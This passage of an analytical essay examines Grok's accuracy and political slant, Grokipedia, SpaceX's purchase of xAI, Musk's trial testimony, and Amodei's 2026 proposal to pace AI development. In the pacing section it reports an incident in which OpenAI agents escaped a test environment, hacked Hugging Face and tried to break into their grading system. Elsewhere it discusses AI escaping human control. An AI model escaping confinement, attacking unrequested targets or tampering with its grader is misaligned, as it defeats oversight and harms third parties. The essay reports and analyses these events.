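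Grok had more trouble with longer answers. The start-up Forum AI put 3,136 questions about news, politics and everyday matters to four chatbots. In *Introducing NewsBench*, it reports at least one factual error in 43% of Grok's answers and 9% of ChatGPT's. On elections, the share of Grok's answers with an error was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI sells this kind of evaluation and used its own AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

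A chatbot can do well on multiple-choice questions and still make an error in nearly half of its long answers. If an answer contains 20 factual claims, and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Grok could reduce the share of its answers that contain an error just by making fewer claims in each one.

In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked six models how to vote in the American midterms. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 66% of Grok 4.3's answers accurate, specific and complete. The table compares the four developers on the three tests, which used different versions of their models.

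| Chatbot | False-premise questions answered correctly (Stanford HAI) | Answers without a factual error (Forum AI) | Accurate and complete voting answers (ISD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 70% | 57% | 66% |
| ChatGPT / GPT | 19% | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini | 55% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude | 46% | 59% | 64% |

OpenAI's models came last on the first test and first on the other two, so rankings depend heavily on the kind of question. Grok's results are respectable, but they don't suggest that it is unusually truthful, despite xAI's promise of truth.

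Grok is weak at interpreting pictures. From February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk. In five months it listed 39 major errors. Grok made 26 of them, alone or with other models, compared with nine for ChatGPT. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow's main station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer for a real one. Full Fact did not publish an error rate, and it sometimes gave the models a link to a post instead of the picture itself. Grok corrected several answers after Full Fact published its articles.

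### Fact-checks on X

Millions of people encounter Grok as a fact-checker, because users of X can reply to any post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025. They hired professional fact-checkers to rate 100 of the posts. Grok's replies agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

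In a later version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which covered 188 posts, the gap nearly closed. Grok agreed with fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, so Grok was almost as good a guide to one fact-checker's verdict as another fact-checker would have been. Professionals disagree so often because many posts mix true and false claims.

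Renault and his colleagues also found that the people who ask Grok are more often Republicans, and that Grok rates posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning ones. Perplexity and human fact-checkers do too. Musk spent heavily to elect Republicans, so Grok regularly contradicts his political allies on his own website.

Wack and Warren studied a sample of 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Perplexity's verdicts matched about four in five of the Grok verdicts that Wack and Warren checked, both true and false, so Grok wasn't just debunking or approving everything. Confirming a true post is useful because Community Notes, the system in which X users correct one another's posts, never displays a note saying that a post is accurate. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts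 carried a displayed note.

Grok's answers are harder to check than a Community Note with a link. Grok named a source in only 30% of its answers, and in most of the others it referred vaguely to reports or searches. Users have also written fewer Community Notes since Grok arrived, according to a working paper that Indicator describes. If Grok is replacing the notes, its mistakes matter more because there are fewer notes that might correct them.

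### Political slant

Musk promotes Grok partly on its politics. In March 2026 he called Grok 4.20 "BASED", internet slang for saying what one thinks even if it offends people (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

The New York Times tested how xAI steers Grok by asking it 41 political questions from a university survey. Reporters used Grok's developer interface and repeated the questions with each system prompt that xAI had published. Only the prompt changed between runs, so the differences in the answers came from xAI's edits. By 11 July 2025, the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version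 for businesses, without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

Some of the changes followed Musk's complaints closely. When asked that July for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became low fertility rates, one of his own chief worries, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The question has no factual answer, so the new reply was no less true than the old one, but it changed after Musk objected, though he had no new evidence.

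Tests of Grok's overall political lean have given conflicting results. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* found that Americans who read political answers from the main models of 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of how evenly models treat the two sides of an argument, ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. Anthropic's result is more credible because companies rarely publish tests that a competitor wins.

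In 2026 the Washington Post found that Grok 4.3 gave only left-wing arguments in 40% of its answers, half the rate of GPT-5.5. It gave more right-wing answers than any other model, though fewer than left-wing ones. On transgender rights it took only the right-wing side, which is also Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that someone at the company may have intervened on that subject. The percentages seem to come from about thirty questions, so small differences mean little. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 leaned towards urgent action on climate change and towards Ukraine in its war with Russia.

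Forum AI found the opposite overall. Among answers that failed Forum AI's neutrality check, Grok's leaned right four times as often as left, while ChatGPT's leaned left sixteen times as often as right. These ratios exclude answers that passed the check, and the tests covered different questions. Grok may well lean left on many policies and right on the subjects that dominate the news.

A model's political leaning is a poor measure of its truthfulness, because the facts need not lie halfway between two parties. Testing it with pairs of opposite statements is more informative. Forum AI gave the models "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Grok at least did not just agree with the user, but a truth-seeking model would have weighed the evidence on both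 sides, as Claude and Gemini did.

### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of 885,279 articles written by Grok, which Musk presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), 56% of the articles were adapted from Wikipedia and were on average 90% similar to the originals. The rest were 13 times as likely as the matching Wikipedia articles to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, which are tiny numbers for a work of this size. Musk would object to letting Wikipedia's editors decide which sources are reliable, but few people would defend Stormfront as a reference.

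*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and had fewer references per word. Where the two differed sharply, Grokipedia cited news media further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art.

The most careful study of its politics is by Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They collected both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, and a language classifier estimated for each sentence whether its author supported conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 members of Congress, past and present, they could compare the result with a score based on votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. Grokipedia's text differs from Wikipedia's by

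shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The biography of a conservative at +0.5 shifts right by 0.18. The biography of a liberal at −0.3 barely shifts, and those of politicians further left shift left. This is why nine in ten Republican biographies moved right and only about half of the Democratic ones did.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences and does not favour a party. They tested for Musk's influence by comparing Republicans in races where his political fund had spent at least $100,000 with other Republicans in similarly contested races, and found no significant difference. The comparison covered only 58 politicians, so it could have missed a small difference. Their classifier also can't always distinguish between text that takes a side and text that describes one. For example, Grokipedia introduces the Ohio governor who signed an abortion ban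 as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which is accurate but warmer than Wikipedia's wording.

Readers could suggest corrections to Grokipedia, and Grok usually decided on them within minutes until it stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, checked 34,519 pages and found 13,002 suggestions waiting. SpaceX's Grokipedia entry still did not mention the company's first public sale of shares weeks after it happened. By the end of September Grok was reviewing articles and suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

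Five months of neglect is hard to reconcile with a project devoted to truth, especially since other chatbots cite Grokipedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) nevertheless thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because AI is good at finding obscure facts in remote parts of the internet.

### Which promise the answers test

Musk has used "truth-seeking" to mean accuracy, candour and a motive for a superintelligence to spare humanity. Nearly all of this evidence is about accuracy. Grok improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026, but so did its competitors.

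Candour is harder to judge, because a blunt answer is good evidence of it only when the answer embarrasses the owner. Grok has often given such answers, most clearly in its verdicts on Republican posts, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that it has also contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. xAI's response has been less impressive. It reversed the instruction that shielded Musk from criticism, but Musk also promised "fixes" for answers that were true or at least defensible. Nobody has yet published a large test comparing Grok's answers to the same questions about Musk and about comparable people, which would show whether it still gives him special treatment.

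The prompt edits also conflict with Musk's warning about forcing an AI to say what it has reason to think is false. A prompt can only tell a model to answer differently; it can't remove what the model has learned. An instruction to ignore every source on one side gives nobody a reason to trust the answer.

None of these studies tests whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would keep people alive.

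## January to August 2026: xAI inside SpaceX

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI. It sold shares to the public in June, renamed xAI as SpaceXAI in July, and in August completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code with AI. During this period SpaceX had to describe its AI business to investors, and Musk had to answer questions about AI safety under oath. These statements are better evidence than Musk's posts and interviews usually are, because American law punishes false statements to investors and in court.

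### Paying for Grok

When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk controlled both companies. xAI had already absorbed X in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its share sale, combines the accounts of all three businesses as if they had always been one. The AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). SpaceX's satellite internet business made $4.4 billion the same year, enough to cover about 70% of the loss.

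The AI segment took a growing share of what SpaceX spent on buildings, chips and other equipment.

| Period | AI capital spending | All capital spending | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 10% |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion | 50% |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $20.7 billion | 61% |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 76% |

By early 2026, SpaceX was putting three quarters of its investment into AI. A full year at that rate would cost $31 billion, and the company told investors to expect substantial increases. It also warned them that its AI products might never become profitable. At the end of March, it owed $29.1 billion.

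SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, and the sale raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). If SpaceX spent all of it on AI, the money would last almost two and a half years at the early 2026 rate of investment.

But SpaceX has other things to spend it on. It wants to build a chip factory called Terafab and to put data centres into orbit, on as many as a million satellites. SpaceX acknowledges that nobody has ever tried to run AI computing in orbit. Nobody could easily repair the chips up there. Someone checking that SpaceX was keeping to a pause could count the chips in a Memphis warehouse, but could not easily inspect those on a million satellites.

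SpaceX presented itself to investors mainly as an AI company. It estimated the potential market for all its businesses at $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Such estimates cover everything customers might one day spend with any supplier, and companies tend to be generous with them. In 2025, the AI segment's revenue was about one eight-thousandth of SpaceX's estimate for the AI market.

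### What SpaceX told investors about risk and control

SpaceX warned investors about AI errors, deepfakes, sycophancy, "AI deception" and cyberattacks, largely as possible causes of lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Companies write such warnings to explain how investors might lose money, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Musk thinks about human extinction.

SpaceX described Grok's risks more frankly than Musk usually does. It wrote that features such as the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode "present heightened risks", including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating claims that people had used its products to make sexualised images of children. It also disclosed that regulators had previously cut off its access to some markets.

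SpaceX also warned that if people come to see AI as "significantly disruptive to society", governments might restrict or prohibit its use, which could harm the business. Three years earlier, Musk had signed a letter calling for a government moratorium. The warning is not evidence that he had changed his mind, since lawyers draft these documents and any AI company might include the same warning, but his financial interests had clearly changed.

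Musk can pause without other shareholders' permission, and they cannot force him to. The shares SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each. Another class carries ten votes per share, and Musk holds more than 90% of it. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts his voting power at 84.3% before the sale and about 83.6% after it, although he owns only about half of the shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers would have "little or no voice" in how the company was run (CII, 2026).

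Musk's control would make an offer by him to stop training more credible in one respect, because he cannot lose a shareholder vote. The head of an ordinary listed company who promised to halt its most important project might lose such a vote before he could keep the promise. Musk could probably keep his, though lenders and shareholders might still sue. But no shareholder could hold him to a promise he had decided to break.

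Several AI safety nonprofits thought investors needed to know more about xAI's safety record and wrote them an open letter while SpaceX was preparing its filing, WIRED reported. Guidelight AI Standards, which two former OpenAI employees had founded, co-wrote the letter. Page Hedley, one of the founders, said that xAI's safety practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". The nonprofits were less critical in the letter, where they credited xAI with expanding an agreement with the White House that allows tests of its models before release, and wrote that xAI's record had not "foreclosed a better future for the company", according to WIRED.

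Four days after the listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's filing did not mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, Bloomberg reported. Many of the people who had built Grok with Musk had left, though he controlled the company more firmly than ever.

### Musk under oath

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in the last week of April, while SpaceX was preparing its share sale. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted up to $134 billion in damages, Altman and Brockman removed, and OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company reversed. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that OpenAI argued he was trying to hold back its growth and help xAI. Winning would have helped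 xAI, since one of its strongest competitors would have lost its leaders and possibly a great deal of money. Musk had that interest whether or not he believed that OpenAI had cheated him.

According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" and told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. This limited what the trial could reveal about Musk's views on those dangers.

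Musk still said a fair amount about the dangers of AI. Besides his remark about AI "killing us all", he testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI", and that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone". His brother had told him it was a "buzzkill". Axios reported that William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the Obama meeting was about AI safety. That was a fair question about the meeting, but it did little to undermine Musk's general account, because he had been warning about AI in public since 2014.

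Musk was less convincing about his own company. He said people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", but then had to concede that xAI was a for-profit company, with the safety risk that brings. According to Axios, he could avoid elaborating because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its share sale, when regulators restrict what a company may say.

Musk responded to the apparent contradiction by saying that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. "That's having your cake and eating it too," he said, according to Bloomberg. The distinction is reasonable, because a donor can feel cheated when a charity becomes a business and still think that other people may run businesses. But it concerns fairness to donors and does not reduce the safety risk he had just said xAI has.

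Savitt also asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card". Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The wording may have confused him, since the usual term is "system card", and Axios suspected he was joking. But Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he admitted not knowing what these cards are, although xAI publishes them. If so, the head of xAI was unfamiliar with its main safety reports. He had nothing to gain from admitting this, so it is better evidence of how much attention he paid to safety testing than his general statements about safety.

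Musk's lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica. When Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk replied that reading such things "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". Savitt had grounds for asking, because Grok had praised Hitler the previous July. But Musk's reply is true, and a model probably has to read some hateful text to recognise it.

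When the pause letter came up, Musk dismissed it as "non-binding". xAI already existed when he signed it, which makes Savitt's question about disclosure harder for Musk to answer. TechYes, in its account of the exchange, wrongly dates the company's founding to shortly after the signature. Savitt also asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source, since Musk had criticised OpenAI for being closed. Musk replied, "No, but it will."

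Savitt got a more precise answer about money. Musk had posted on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. Under oath, he said that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and that his reputation and ideas had also been worth a great deal, Bloomberg reported. They may well have been, but his post had claimed more than two and a half times the money he gave, which is a reason to be cautious about his unsworn statements.

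Altman later testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was a defendant, so his account deserves some caution. In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

### Cursor and two new Groks

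In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was having it rebuilt "from the foundations up", according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). Grok was particularly weak at programming, which had become one of the most valuable uses of AI. xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's Claude to write code.

Musk's remedy was to buy Cursor. In April SpaceX announced a partnership with the company that included an option to buy it, and in June SpaceX decided to do so. It paid $60 billion, entirely in its own shares, and closed the deal on or around 15 August. Between April and the closing, 45 employees left Cursor, but the company was hiring quickly and had grown overall.

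SpaceXAI had been using Cursor's data before SpaceX owned Cursor. Musk said that Grok 4.5 was based on a foundation model called V9, which had 1.5 trillion parameters, and that SpaceXAI had added Cursor data in extra training. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that V9 was three times the size of the model that then answered most questions on X. It was also nearly five times the size of Grok-1. The amount of compute used to train V9 can't be determined from its size alone.

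V9 finished training in late May, and Musk at first expected to release it in mid-June. Grok 4.5 instead went to testers at SpaceX and Tesla at the end of June and to the public on 8 July. SpaceXAI and Cursor postponed the release by a few days at the last moment to make the model more efficient, according to an internal memo described in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). They did not delay it further for the model card, which came out six days after the release.

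PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) quotes Musk calling Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", meaning that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus, but "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". The internal memo contained a more modest forecast, that Grok 4.5 would be competitive in some respects.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and performed nearly as well as the best models on the market. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 62, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

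The number of people using the Grok app each day fell by 28% between April and early July, and its market share dropped from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June, PYMNTS reported. SpaceXAI had nearly caught up in ability, but losing users gave it a commercial reason to go even faster.

### A model from scratch every month

On 28 June Musk, who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, said that his company would release models "completely trained from scratch" in each of the remaining six months of the year. Training from scratch means starting with random parameters, whereas developers often save time and compute by continuing to train an existing model.

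SpaceXAI kept to the monthly schedule in July and August, but probably did not train a new model from scratch each month as promised. Grok 4.5 can count as the July model, although its foundation model had finished training a month before Musk announced the plan. SiliconANGLE attributes much of the improvement in Grok 4.6 to a longer training run, which used AI-generated data designed to improve the model's reasoning. The version number and the five weeks between the two releases suggest that SpaceXAI extended the training of Grok 4.5 rather than starting again. If so, it released only one new model trained from scratch in the two months, and Grok 4.6 would still have 1.5 trillion parameters, fewer than the "multiple trillions" that SpaceX had described to investors.

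The plan was physically possible. At the end of 2025 xAI had computing power equal to about 615,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, all of those chips together could perform, in 30 days,

615,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. SpaceXAI could therefore have trained a model of that size every month, but doing so would have left no chips for answering users or running experiments. It was also adding chips, and the power capacity of its data centres rose by about a quarter in the first three months of 2026, according to SpaceX.

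A company can keep a monthly schedule without using more computation by dividing the same chips among many small training runs instead of using them all for one large one. The main safety problem is that evaluators would have a few weeks at most to test each model before the next one arrived.

### The staff meeting in August

Musk spoke to Cursor's whole staff for the first time on or around 15 August. Five unnamed insiders described the meeting to The Information, and other outlets relied on its report. They said Musk told staff that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries but his AI company had fallen behind, and that he was not used to losing. According to them, he also praised Anthropic, then said that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build the technology before other companies did.

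These are journalists' summaries of what attendees remembered, and a small change of wording could alter the argument. SpaceX had not responded to a request for comment when Pearl wrote about the meeting. Still, five sources are a fair number, and half of the argument was already public, because in February Musk had told Patel much the same thing about control.

Landymore wrote in Futurism that the argument made "zero sense", because if AI will escape human control whoever builds it, it should not matter who builds it first. A country might build nuclear weapons to deter others from using theirs, but Landymore compared Musk to someone who expects everyone to die in a nuclear war and wants to build the biggest bomb anyway. Landymore added that Musk, unlike Anthropic, had not even argued that his own company would build AI more safely.

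The objection is correct that the conclusion does not follow from the argument as reported. It would follow more easily with the further premise that the builder shapes the AI's goals and the AI keeps them after nobody can control it. Parents cannot control their adult children either, but they have usually had some influence on their character. If this premise is true, losing control makes it more important who builds the AI, because nobody will be able to correct its goals later. Musk has argued for something like this premise elsewhere, when he said that a truth-seeking Grok would want humanity to survive. The argument he reportedly gave in August is therefore incomplete but understandable.

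It also depends on SpaceX being better than its competitors at giving an AI good goals. As with the founding of xAI, working faster does good only if SpaceX's AI would be safer than its competitors' by enough to outweigh the danger added by the haste. Musk can fairly say that nobody has shown that his competitors know how to give an AI reliable goals, but xAI's record with Grok gives little reason to think it would do better.

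By using the word "inevitable", Musk also assumes that somebody will build AI that escapes human control. Someone else who was certain that AI would escape might conclude that nobody should build it. Only a handful of companies could build such a system soon, and Musk ran one of them. When the owner of such a company tells his staff that nobody can prevent it, he makes that outcome a little more likely.

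Musk had also said in 2023 that AGI was inevitable and that he would rather take part than watch, but the need to be first was new. In 2023 he had wanted a "third horse" in the race and said he opposed a future in which one company was in control. A company can prevent a monopoly by coming a close third, so that goal did not require getting ahead of the others. The August argument is closer to the one Achiam remembered from 2018, when Musk reportedly wanted to build AGI quickly because anybody else might do the wrong thing with it.

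The change matters for any later offer to pause. Even someone who expects AI to be uncontrollable has much to gain from racing alone if he believes that whoever builds it first will set its goals. Competitors would have good reason to doubt such a person's promise to stop. Pearl similarly said that the reported remarks are most troubling for people who agree with Musk that AI will escape control but do not trust him to build it. Musk was trying to motivate new employees and may have overstated the case for speed. But he did not need to tell programmers that the technology would become uncontrollable to make them work harder, which suggests that he meant at least that part.

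## September to December 2026: a second call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Musk backed a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for all AI companies to slow down. Four weeks earlier, he had reportedly told Cursor's staff that SpaceX had to build AI before other companies did. Musk had far more to slow down than in March 2023, when xAI had no model and perhaps no chips. He also had a new interest in the matter, because SpaceX had been renting computing power to Anthropic since May.

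### Pacing instead of pausing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

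His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
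3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on other people.

The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone much or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about institutions, because the signatories of 2023 wanted to use the six months to set up outside audits and regulators, and the companies could have used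 both by the summer of 2026.

Amodei's plan handles verification better than the 2023 letter, which left the question open. A laboratory is more likely to slow down if it expects to find out when a competitor cheats, and evaluators working inside the competitor's offices could tell it. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

But the evaluators would need to know what counts as slow, and the plan is vaguer about this than the letter, which at least named a model. If AI's help doubled the speed of progress and every company then cut its speed by a third, the companies would still be moving a third faster than before the doubling. Amodei conceded that progress "will still seem fast". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

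### How much time a lead can buy

The most common objection was that China would not slow down. Amodei largely accepted this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down more than that.

A small calculation shows how tight this limit is. Let L be the American lead, measured in months of progress at the normal speed, and suppose the American companies slow to a fraction s of that speed while the Chinese ones carry on as before. The Americans lose 1 − s months of their lead every month, so the Chinese catch up after

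T = L / (1 − s)

months. By then the Americans are (1 − s) × T months behind where they would otherwise have been, which is exactly L. With a lead of eight months, slowing to half speed brings the Chinese level after 16 months, and slowing to three quarters brings them level after 32. In both cases the Americans have gained eight months for safety work. They can choose how to spread the delay, but they can't make it longer than their lead.

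Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A slowdown by the democracies alone could provide that only if their lead over China were that long. Otherwise he would need China's agreement, which he and his critics all consider the hardest step. This reasoning is a little too pessimistic, because companies that are behind learn from those ahead and would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did.

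Some critics distrusted the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In 2023 people had suspected Musk of wanting a pause because he was behind, but a company that is ahead can also gain from a slower race, because it can keep its lead with less effort. Almost anyone able to slow frontier AI development has some commercial reason to want a slowdown or oppose one, so the terms of a proposal are a better guide to its merits than the commercial position of the person who makes it.

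### Musk's reply and Altman's

Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

Of the four men who backed a slower pace that Saturday, only Musk had signed the pause letter. Berkowitz wrongly wrote in Axios that Musk's reply was a shock because he had "pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". Berkowitz may have been thinking of the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which Musk did not sign. The mistake makes Musk's reply look like a change of mind. He was repeating a position he had taken three and a half years earlier, and he had spent the years in between building one of the largest AI companies in the world.

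Altman made a specific promise, whereas Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to nothing. Altman's post called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and added that "we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post in full. In an interview released that day, Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He might not keep his promise to admit evaluators, but anyone can later ask him who they are and what they have seen.

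They were also ambiguous. Amodei had proposed evaluators, limits on the rate of progress and talks with China, and someone could agree with him about the danger but reject all three. For Musk, it also mattered a great deal which companies the limits would bind. The formula for China also applies to a domestic company that is behind. If SpaceXAI were four months behind and only the leaders slowed to half speed, it would catch up in eight months. If every company slowed equally, SpaceXAI would stay four months behind. A rival who wanted to catch up would therefore endorse the essay and hope the limits applied only to the leaders, while a conditional supporter would accept either version.

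In Musk's favour, he had something to lose this time, because Colossus could train models well above GPT-4's level and a strict limit would have affected his company immediately. He also replied within an hour, before Altman and Hassabis had made it easy to agree. But by 2026 he had promised investors rapid growth, told his staff they had to catch up, and announced a new model every month until the end of the year. He did not say which of these plans would change.

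SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.8 within days. This did not contradict anything Musk had written, because Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, and SpaceXAI had presumably started work on Grok 4.8 before the essay appeared. But it suggests that the endorsement had no immediate effect on the company's schedule.

### Who acted on the essay

On the evening the essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was either an election trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in the companies' favour.

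Sacks's test is too strict, because someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Sacks also thought that slowing down would let China catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he considered a mistake. His test makes more sense when applied to admitting evaluators, because a company can do that without falling behind, even if no other company does. Admitting them is also a burden, which makes it evidence of sincerity, much like the open inspection that Musk could have offered in 2023.

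Anthropic issued the second call to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. It proposes five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. It also says that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily.

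Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He believed that people can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The choice between pacing and pausing depends on whether the optimism is justified. Slowing down is enough if a year or two of research is likely to make AI safe, but if nobody knows how to do that, a delay of fixed length only postpones the disaster.

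Amodei also rejected a justification close to the one that Musk reportedly gave in August. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy was to set an example that competitors would feel pressure to follow, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admitted that an example works best when the leading company sets it and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. So Anthropic, too, has added to the race it wants to slow. The companies differed in what they gave up that autumn to make an agreement easier, as Anthropic let outsiders in and OpenAI said it would do the same.

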